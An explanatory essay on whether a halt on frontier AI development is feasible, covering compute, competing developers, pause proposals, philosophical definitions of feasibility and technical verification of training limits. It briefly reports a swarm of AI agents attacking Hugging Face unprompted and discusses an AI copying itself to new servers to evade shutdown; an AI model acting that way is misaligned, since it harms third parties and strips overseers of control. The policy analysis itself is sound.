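# What it means for a halt on frontier AI to become infeasible

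## Frontier AI and the calls to halt it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building their successors. In late 2026, these models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some researchers and politicians want companies or governments to halt work on the successors. A halt is a temporary or open-ended stop to a specified AI activity by specified actors, and a pause is a halt with a planned end. Calls for a halt have become more common since 2023, as have objections that they come too late.

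### How developers make and run a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, software runs the network on an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later stages use the same kind of adjustment on other material. For example, the model attempts a programming problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the weights shift to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

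Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is a great deal of it. Developers run it on specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's, that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. The chips split the calculation and must constantly pool their results, so developers pack them into data centres and join them with very fast links. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at a single site in Texas.

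In AI, "compute" means both the chips and the calculation they perform. By Fithian's figures, the Astra run used at least 400,000 to 600,000 chip-months of compute. A developer with 10,000 similar chips would need forty to sixty months for the same run, and the frontier would have advanced long before it finished.

Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Running the model is called inference. The model uses its weights, which are now fixed, to predict the word that follows the user's text. The software adds that word to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. One answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, and a small group of linked chips can run one copy of a large model, though serving millions of customers requires data centres, as training does. Deployment means putting a model to use, inside or outside the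 company that built it.

A halt on training would leave existing models in place. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that if governments stopped companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful, people would go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do today.

Developers now use their models internally to help build the next ones. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model designs and trains a better successor without human guidance. Nobody claims to have reached that, but partial help from AI already affects the pace of development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI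 model over safety concerns* (2026), METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself.

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed to reach a given capability, complicates every plan to limit AI by limiting chips. Rodriguez compares a cap on compute to a cap on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose early 2025 model rivalled the best American ones while reportedly using a fraction of the compute. If better methods halved the compute behind an Astra-level model, the developer with 10,000 chips would need twenty to thirty months on the same hardware instead of forty to sixty.

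### How far apart the developers are

Few companies work at the frontier, and most of them are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their main pursuers are Chinese, with DeepSeek and Alibaba among the best known. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* writes that the Chinese are "only a few months behind" and that the lead among the American companies changes hands regularly.

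Neither figure is a measurement. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay at his own company was a real sacrifice, and a closer race makes that sacrifice look larger. Still, he is well placed to know, and the column also suggests a close race.

His estimate does not separately cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. These matter a good deal to any halt, because an order to stop training does not affect copies that people already have. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their weights, so the best open model is probably not much further behind the frontier than the best Chinese model.

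A lead in months is also an imprecise measure, because if the leader doubles its speed, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a twelve-month lead did before. The lead is also only a rough guide to catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the capability of a leader that has stopped. If every American company had stopped on the day of Amodei's essay, his figures would suggest that Chinese developers would catch up within about a year. That assumes they could keep up their speed alone, but followers borrow methods from leaders, and a leader that has stopped offers little new to borrow. Chinese developers are also short of chips. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

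### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The first call to reach a wide public was an open letter in March 2023. More than 1,000 researchers and technology figures, including Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The request was specific about the activity, the level of capability, the actors and the minimum duration, but the laboratories carried on training.

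Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign, and neither did some prominent critics of the industry. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, recounts that AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the signatories had focused on hypothetical future threats rather than present misuse of AI. Amodei (2026) instead argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody could have used the extra time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI (make it behave as people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

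Others had meanwhile begun to call for a prohibition rather than a pause. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, drew on the history of arms control and on research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. He proposed a global treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Scher acknowledged that verification would be hard, particularly distinguishing benign AI work from dangerous work. Two months later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain. The prohibition would not be lifted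 until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

In 2026 AI companies made more qualified calls of their own. Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. The headline of an Agence France-Presse report on the announcement, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026), somewhat overstated this request. In September, Amodei took the name of his goal from the title of a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

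Amodei was alarmed that AI was speeding up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both welcomed the essay. But Amodei stated that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and although OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training during the autumn, neither stopped releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted in *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

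Outside the companies, the demands were much stronger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. In early October, Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen other researchers proposed stopping the training of new frontier models for ten years. They would secure the halt by replacing today's chips with ones that can run models but can't practically train them.

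Amodei followed up on 30 November with an outline for legislation that included risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and limits on training or deploying models whose safety measures lag behind their capabilities. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

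Critics thought Amodei's plan fell well short. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, and Sanders remarked that a driver racing towards a cliff does not merely ease off the pedal. Both comments appear in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), from the openly progressive American news site Common Dreams. Someone can accept all of Amodei's plan and still oppose a halt, as he does.

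### What "can" means in the dispute

Amodei (2026) gives the clearest statement of the view that a halt is infeasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely.

Great benefits and good prospects for safety are reasons not to want a halt, but they don't make one harder to carry out. Only the remark about authoritarian states bears on feasibility, and it relies on Amodei's unstated premise that those states would continue while everyone else stopped. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". So he does not doubt that his own company could stop, but he seems to think it infeasible that all the others would.

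Fithian told Nautilus that a handful of governments "really can choke off and govern the supply of new chips" for AI. The supply chain is so concentrated that one Dutch company makes all the machines for the most advanced chip printing. Fithian is describing what governments could do if they chose to, and his plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. Asked what the hardest part was, Holliday said it was possibly just the political willingness.

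The two statements are compatible. Governments may have the means to stop frontier training, as Fithian says, but never use them, in which case Amodei is right about the outcome.

Only some of the claims that frontier AI "cannot" be stopped are about enforcement. A speaker quoted in Das (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, says "You cannot stop these models from getting better" and cites business pressure and China, which is a point about incentives. The executives in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, so they want governments to step in. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that knowledge, once spread, "cannot be uninvented". That is true, but a halt on training need not uninvent anything. TechCentral.ie's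 *The great threat from artificial intelligence* grants that nobody can stop people writing code, but adds that governments can still stop them training models by controlling the chips.

The people who say "not for much longer" do not all have the same deadline in mind either. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He could mean a year to prevent a disaster or a year to impose a halt. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, is writing about the halt itself and expects a pause to be hard now and harder once AI reaches human level. Rodriguez describes one way this could happen. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind, but once AI does all the research, a rival could do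 several months' worth of work in that time, so stopping first becomes a steadily greater disadvantage.

Holliday expects that a serious AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable. That would make a halt easier to choose, even as better algorithms made it harder to enforce.

Nobody can settle whether a halt on frontier AI is infeasible without first specifying for whom, by what means and with what losses. The claim also depends on which activity would stop (training, deployment, release or research) and who would stop it, which might be one company, one country, the United States and China together, or all states. It is then possible to test separately whether governments could enforce that halt, whether the economy could bear it, and whether governments could choose it. The remaining question is whether feasibility declines gradually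 or vanishes at a point of no return, which affects which indicators to watch and what to do before the answer is known.

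## Stating the claim: infeasible for whom, by what means, at what cost

People usually drop an infeasible proposal without weighing its merits, but they keep discussing one that is merely expensive or unpopular. Political philosophers began to study feasibility closely only this century, largely because of the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. If that principle holds, anyone who shows that governments cannot halt frontier AI has also shown that they have no duty to.

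### Success if the actor tried

In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), Brennan and Southwood define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", and they apply this to governments and companies as well as to individuals. They argue that being feasible is different from being possible or likely. No law of logic or nature prevents someone without medical training from carrying out a delicate brain operation, but it is not feasible for him because he would fail if he tried. Their example of something unlikely but feasible is a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Going is feasible for him because he could easily get there if he tried.

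Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from a similar idea, that a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, works it out in two formulas. In the first, an outcome O is feasible if and only if some agent has available, within the relevant period, an action A for which

P(O | A) > 0

In words, the outcome has some chance of happening if the agent takes the action. Only hard constraints can reduce that chance to zero. Some are permanent, such as the laws of logic and physics. Others are temporary, such as the limit of a construction budget after the builder has raised all the money he can.

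In politics the answer to this yes-or-no test is nearly always yes, so Lawford-Smith thinks it useful only for ruling out hopeless proposals. Her second formula measures feasibility by degree, as P(O | maxA), the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the available action most likely to bring it about. Soft constraints lower this probability without reducing it to zero. The most obvious ones are economic, institutional and cultural. For example, a reform that offends a country's religion is possible, but it will meet more resistance than one that doesn't. She imagines a vineyard whose grapes will soon rot. If there is even a tiny chance that a lone worker could pick them all in time, the yes-or-no test rates the job as feasible for both the worker and a whole fruit-pickers' union, but the measure by degree shows that the union is more likely to succeed.

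Almost any version of a halt on frontier AI is feasible in the yes-or-no sense, because a halt breaks no law of physics. Someone who calls a halt infeasible must mean that even the best attempt would probably fail, and should say how likely failure is.

The probability also depends on who makes the attempt. Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's own motivation, because unwillingness should not excuse anyone, but she counts everyone else's motivation among the circumstances. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans emigrate, since he need only lift the restrictions, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, since he would have to lift them first.

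### Could the government bring itself to do it?

Suppose a government has thirty large data centres on its territory. It knows where they all are, controls the electricity grid and has a loyal police force, so it could close all of them tomorrow. It will not, because ministers would lose tax revenue and would probably lose the next election.

By Brennan and Southwood's definition, the closure is feasible, because the buildings would be shut by evening if ministers gave the order. The ministers' refusal to give it doesn't affect feasibility, and neither does the father's lie-in.

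Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects to assuming, when judging feasibility, that the agent tries. He starts from the production possibility frontier in economics, which marks the most that an economy can produce with its labour, capital and raw materials. He adds technology, institutions and motivation, including political will, to these inputs. A state of affairs is then feasible only if people can bring it about with the resources they have, or with those they could obtain by converting or investing them. A government that cannot summon the will to close its data centres lacks an input, just as it would if it had no police. But it can build up motivation by using some of its institutional capacity, which it then can't use for anything else.

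Ordinary speech gives Wiens some support. He quotes Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary reductions in greenhouse gases because doing more would constrain its growth. As Wiens reads him, part of the obstacle was the Indian government's reluctance to give up that growth. Such reluctance is not always blameworthy. Well-meaning agents may be afraid to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do the same. Wiens suggests that international economic cooperation broke down in this way between the world wars. Similarly, a government might keep its data centres open only because it could not be sure that a rival was closing its own.

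Southwood gives a stranger example in the survey *The feasibility issue*. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and sees someone drowning among harmless ones. He would easily save the person if he tried, but his phobia makes him incapable of trying. The rescue is feasible by the conditional definition, and many people find that conclusion wrong.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, defends the opposite view. He holds that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed, provided she tried and didn't give up, so she may be able to do something she is unable to will. In a later article he describes Bill, who is able to take his rubbish out but can't bring himself to do it. Estlund is concerned with moral excuses, and argues that men who cannot stand to be in a business meeting with a woman still have a duty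 not to discriminate. Estlund adds that threats and incentives often change what people can bring themselves to do.

Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, reply that this distinction doesn't save the conditional definition, because any version that handles the phobia cases leaves the definition open to other obvious counterexamples.

Philosophers have not settled whether a phobia can make an act infeasible for the person who has it, but a government is made up of many people. When a prime minister says that she cannot close the data centres, the obstacle may well be other people, such as coalition partners who would resign, judges who would suspend the order, or legislators who would repeal it. Their motives are circumstances for her, and they lower the probability that she would succeed. They are not circumstances for the state as a whole, which includes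 the judges and legislators, so the closure remains highly feasible for the state even though "the government can't" may be true of its head.

The hardest case is a government that would gladly close its data centres if its rival did the same, but is too afraid to go first. Wiens would presumably count that fear as a constraint, and Estlund would presumably reply that the government can close them and does not. Both could agree that police would enforce an order to close and grid operators would cut the power, that the government will not give the order, and that it might if it had reliable assurance about its rival. A claim that a halt is infeasible is therefore clearer if it states separately what would happen if governments tried and whether anything could lead them to try.

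### An option that governments could keep or lose

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most useful definition for AI. Under this definition, major governments have preserved the option to restrain AI if they would still be able to impose sufficient restrictions should they come to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks.

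The definition is conditional, so whether it is met does not depend on whether any government believes this now or ever will. A government's current lack of interest in a halt is therefore no evidence that the option has gone, and a sudden wave of public alarm would not show that it remains.

Brennan and Southwood suppose that the agent tries, while Barnett supposes only that governments come to see the danger. Governments that see the danger may still fail to make a joint attempt to halt. If the United States and China were at war, leaders on both sides might conclude that AI threatened everyone's existence and still find it extraordinarily hard to rebuild the channels for negotiating. The option to halt could be lost this way even if chips remained as easy to count and switch off as before. Barnett therefore lists political developments among the ways to lose the option, alongside the spread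 of hardware, the erosion of compute thresholds and the creation of dangerous models.

An actor can also lose an option through its own actions. In a standard case that Brennan and Southwood discuss, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six, and at five goes to see a film at a cinema 65 minutes away. He could still keep his promise at 4:55, but not at five. Unlike Adams, governments may not know exactly when they lose the option of a halt, because, as Barnett says, nobody currently knows how far AI hardware would have to spread before it was too late.

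Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls preparing for restraint "building the brakes". He thinks the case for it is strong, but that some uses of the brakes could do more harm than good.

### Unenforceable, ruinous or politically impossible

Three separate obstacles can make a halt infeasible, and any one of them can be present without the others.

Technical unenforceability means governments could not detect or stop violations of a halt, even if they wanted to. Barnett's extreme example is a world where a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. No agency could monitor every gaming computer to enforce a ban on such training, even if every government wanted the ban and it did little economic harm because businesses could keep using the safe models they already had.

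A halt is economically ruinous if it would cost more than a society could bear, not just more than it would like to pay. Suppose AI models run a country's hospitals, payment system and electricity grid, and its rivals would trust nothing less than a complete shutdown. Barnett describes such a shutdown as a last resort, in which states power off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm this. Inspectors can easily check that a building has no power, and a sufficiently alarmed government might give the order. But it would soon have to turn the chips back on or let the hospitals fail.

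A cost that a society could not bear is easily confused with one it would rather not bear. Some theorists define the feasible as whatever is achievable without undue cost, and Southwood objects that this merges two questions. A very costly option may still deserve consideration if the alternatives cost more, whereas an infeasible one does not. Lawford-Smith gives the example of Brett, who could stage his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage. Doing so would take all his time and resources, but it is still feasible. She does, however, count the absolute limit of a budget as a hard constraint. A halt is therefore ruinous in the strict sense only if it would use up something that a society cannot replace or do without, so that the halt would break down before its planned end. A stock-market crash would be a serious reason against a halt, but it would not make the halt ruinous in this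 sense unless it had that effect.

A halt is politically impossible if nothing could bring the actors able to impose it to choose it or keep to it. Two states with a handful of well-monitored data centres each, and economies that could easily do without new models, might still refuse to admit foreign inspectors to their military sites. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive checks today, but he also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START arms-reduction treaties, despite deep mutual distrust. A refusal today is therefore weak evidence of impossibility. A halt would not be politically impossible for the government with thirty data centres if one frightening accident could change its ministers' minds.

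One obstacle can produce another. States that do not trust the devices for monitoring chips may resort to switching the chips off, and the economic cost of doing so may reduce voters' support for the halt. These obstacles still need different remedies, because a better monitoring device does not help if a government refuses to let inspectors install it.

### Halts that are unwise or pointless

People sometimes call a halt infeasible when their objection is about something else. Southwood describes how people judge a proposal infeasible because they think it unlikely or wrong, or because they have quietly replaced it with a more demanding one. For instance, they dismiss a carbon-neutral economy when they have only judged it infeasible to have one without higher petrol prices. Someone who dismisses a two-year halt on training because nobody could suppress AI for ever has made the same substitution.

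Amodei and Carlsmith both treat infeasibility and undesirability as separate objections. Carlsmith doubts the feasibility of international restraint in particular, since no international body has the powers that a government has at home. He also worries that successful restraint could concentrate power over AI dangerously or cede ground to authoritarian regimes. The distinction matters when the evidence changes, because proof that the next models would be dangerous could make an undesirable halt desirable but would not make hidden chips easier to find.

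A halt can also be easy to carry out and achieve little. One company can stop training whenever its directors choose. Carlsmith calls this dropping out of the race, and notes that whoever stays in will go on creating the risk the company wanted to avoid. The company could still do some good by putting more of its resources into safety research and sharing the results.

Lawford-Smith gives the comparable example of a gambler who bets all her money on black, hoping to double it. She can place the bet very easily, but her chance of winning is slightly less than half. Similarly, a company that decided to stop would almost certainly end its own training but probably not anyone else's. People who say that a company "can't" stop often mean that its stopping would not end frontier development, which no company can do alone.

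### A template for the claim

A claim about stopping AI becomes testable once it specifies the actor, the activity, the duration, the required assurance, the acceptable cost and the date.

Claims that a halt is infeasible leave out the actor more often than the means or the cost. Brennan and Southwood observe that people who say "we ought to" do something often have some particular others in mind, such as the management. "We can't stop AI" is similarly unclear about who "we" are. Lawford-Smith would not count humanity as an agent, because it is an uncoordinated collection of people with no procedure for making decisions. Southwood thinks that restricting feasibility claims to agents may exclude too much, since some of the most important questions in politics are about whether a disunited group could come to act together. A claim that names the United States and China identifies who would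 have to act together, but leaves open whether they could.

A halt might cover training above a certain scale or any use of AI at all, and its duration can matter just as much. Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research, because better methods would otherwise make the limits on compute less effective. Governments might therefore manage a three-month halt but not a ten-year one.

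Required assurance is how sure the parties must be that nobody is cheating. Barnett designs his regime for states that want high assurance about their rivals, and says it would be less useful to governments willing to accept much lower assurance. A halt might be infeasible for governments that insist on catching every violation but feasible for those that would settle for catching most of them.

The acceptable cost also needs to be explicit. Otherwise, opponents can call any halt infeasible by rejecting its costs, and supporters can call any halt feasible by ignoring them.

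Finally, the claim depends on the date the attempt begins, which determines what the actor could prepare by then. Lawford-Smith thinks it would be strange to call voting infeasible for citizens who have not registered but could easily do so online before the election. Similarly, governments that lack reliable chip-monitoring devices today may be able to build them in time for a halt that starts in two years.

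Barnett writes in his abstract that "The window may be closing" without specifying an actor, activity or date, though he explains at length in the paper what he means. The values in this table are one possible reading of that sentence, chosen for illustration.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | The United States and China, acting together |
| Activity | All training runs above an agreed compute threshold |
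| Duration | Five years |
| Required assurance | A 90 per cent chance of detecting any prohibited run before it finishes |
| Acceptable cost | Inspections of data centres, but no shutdown of existing models |
| Date | An attempt that begins on 1 January 2029, compared with one that begins on 1 January 2027 |

The rewritten claim is that if the United States and China began a five-year halt on all training above an agreed compute threshold on 1 January 2027, they would have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting any prohibited run before it finished, without shutting down existing models. The claim is also that their chance would be below 90 per cent if they began on 1 January 2029.

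Barnett might well not endorse this claim, because he thinks nobody yet understands AI development well enough to locate such a limit in advance. But the claim is now about enforcement, and evidence can count for or against it, such as a reliable estimate of how many chips governments have lost track of or a trial of monitoring devices. A refusal by either government to negotiate would not count, because the claim already assumes that both try.

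Someone who thinks the political opportunity for a halt is disappearing needs to make a different claim, for example that by 2029 only a catastrophe could persuade both governments to admit inspectors to their military data centres. That could be true even if inspectors, once admitted, would find every prohibited run.

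## What is halted: training, deployment, release or research

Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model stopped little of the company's work. Pretraining will start in January instead of November, but customers kept access to all the current models, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Small-scale research also continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei's proposals for legislation also treat these activities separately. Regulators could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company, and blocking one would leave the others running, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

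### What each halt leaves running

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish three activities that authorities may need to restrict: training, inference and post-training (further training of a model that already has its basic abilities). A measure that restricts one may have no effect on the others.

Most proposals for a halt begin with large training runs. They rely on a compute threshold, a legal limit on how many arithmetic operations a run may use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists eight proposals, only four of which give a figure for this limit. The figures vary by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 operations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) to 10^27 in the proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre. OpenAI's open model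 gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale, while Miotti and Aguirre would not require a licence for it, because their licensing or monitoring starts at 10^25. All four proposals would leave smaller runs and the use of existing models largely alone.

If governments stopped only new training runs, developers could go on improving the models they already had, including those trained on an enormous scale. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, a tenth of what they allow for a new model.

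A halt could also cover developers' use of their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests about nine months. Companies could still train and sell models and do research with older ones. Under a long wait, customers would probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build a successor.

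Halting public deployment has the opposite effect, because a company can keep using a model it does not sell. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That is a commercial sacrifice, but holding back a product need not delay its successor.

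The same blogger dismisses the November delay because Anthropic's products kept shipping on schedule. That is weak evidence, since a delay in pretraining would not affect products until the next model was due to go on sale. He is right, though, that outsiders can see what a company releases but not when it starts a training run.

A halt on releasing weights would stop developers from publishing models for anyone to download. They could still sell access to models on their own servers, where they can refuse a customer or withdraw a feature. Copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

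Research is the hardest of these activities to define. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data, so a durable halt would have to address all three. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^24 operations when the halt began would need only 10^22 a little over four years later. Under their rules, governments do not monitor runs below 10^22, so anyone could then legally train a model that the halt had originally forbidden.

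Progress might slow during a halt, because researchers test many new methods on large clusters of chips. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. They would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines monitoring, but allow specialised AI such as the software in self-driving cars. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

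Governments could also halt the production of AI chips. Barnett and colleagues note that a few dozen advanced factories make them, and that these are so large and expensive that rival states could easily check whether they had stopped. Existing chips would go on training and running models, so the plan assumes that nobody has yet built enough hardware for dangerous AI. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the assumption becomes less plausible with every year of production.

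### Why training is easier to stop than use

A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett points out that a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. Governments therefore have a much better chance of stopping a model's training than its use.

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100, and a developer needs all of them for five months to train a frontier model. The chips have to be at one site or a few closely linked ones, and inspectors who control those sites can stop the run. The finished weights might take up about a terabyte, as those of the largest open models do. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold the weights, so the 100,000 chips could be split into 6,250 groups, each able to run the model on its own.

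If inspectors lost track of one chip in a hundred, the 1,000 missing chips would need 500 months, or more than forty years, to repeat the training run, even working together perfectly. But they could run 62 copies of the finished model immediately. Finding 99 per cent of the chips would therefore be enough to prevent training, but not use.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues' agreement would let anyone keep that many outside a monitored facility, so all 6,250 hosts would be legal. This limit is reasonable as long as the models run on those chips are harmless. If the models were harmful, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, many of them in ordinary offices and universities.

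The example may somewhat overstate the danger of using a model, because one copy can do only so much work. A project that needed thousands of copies working together would need a large cluster, which governments would already be watching. Barnett makes this point about models that become more capable when they run for longer on each problem. The example may also understate how hard training is to stop, since developers are learning to spread a run over many distant clusters. Barnett warns that future methods might blur the distinction between training and inference.

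### When a finished model is itself dangerous

A halt on training is enough only while existing models are safe to use. Once someone has trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, governments also have to control inference, across the 6,250 hosts rather than in the one cluster.

Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes a model that could cause large-scale harm directly, one that could help build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. A model that can automate AI research may be the easiest to underestimate, because it might do no harm by itself. But people could use it to improve training methods until a dangerous successor needed less compute than the legal limit. Restrictions on human researchers would do little to prevent this.

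Deleting the model would not solve the problem. If a government trained a dangerous model and then destroyed every copy, a rival would have no reliable way to confirm it. Training normally spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions, and a terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive. Even a tamper-proof record of the training run would not be conclusive, because someone with access to the hardware might work out the weights from the physical signals it gives off. The developer, which is asking to be trusted, has the best access. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

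The rival would therefore want to monitor everything the developer ran and check that nobody was copying the weights elsewhere. Even that might not satisfy it, because someone could have copied them before the monitoring began.

If the weights leaked to a small group, the authorities might stop further copies from spreading, but they would struggle to prove it. If the developer published the weights, thousands of people might download them. Barnett thinks it very likely that such a model could run on an unmonitored cluster, which could make it effectively impossible to prevent its use. An AI able to find computing power and copy itself to new servers would not need a person to hide it. Barnett notes that such a system could spread widely and still be harmless, but a dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

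After any of these events, a training halt could still prevent even more dangerous models, but it would no longer be enough, and the additional controls would be far more intrusive. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to halt training before anyone produces a dangerous model. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict when a larger run will produce one, so they set a threshold low enough to forbid some models that people already use safely.

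### Selling AI without improving it

The AI Futures Project proposes a simple temporary halt in which companies could use their compute only to run inference for outside customers. Any remaining chips would sit idle, so companies would have no compute to train or test new models. A government could impose the rule quickly because auditors would have to check what the chips were doing, but not judge whether a particular experiment was dangerous. Companies would keep selling their existing models, which makes this the mildest form of a halt for them and their customers.

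The rule is stricter than a compute threshold in one respect, because it also forbids small training runs and safety experiments. The AI Futures Project would like to let safety research continue, but notes that regulators would find it hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, so it treats the rule as a stopgap. A later version might require companies to use 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. They would have to publish the results of that research, so any company that used it to improve its models would also help its competitors.

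Companies could still prepare for the end of the halt. A developer could sell its model to a friendly firm, which would use it to write practice problems with graded solutions and send them back as training data. The developer could also save its customers' conversations to train on later. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to enforce this. Staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

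Internationally, the rule would be harder to introduce without preparation, because governments would want stronger proof than a company auditor can provide. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. The rule would also be the wrong one if an existing model were dangerous to use, because it devotes every chip to running models.

### Months, a decade or no fixed end

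Barnett expects a halt of more than a few months to need some limits on research, because research keeps reducing the compute needed to train a given model. At a threefold improvement each year, that compute would fall by about a quarter in three months, which governments could probably ignore. Over ten years it would fall by a factor of about 59,000, so a model that first took 10^27 operations to train, the highest limit in any of the proposals, would take less than 2 × 10^22.

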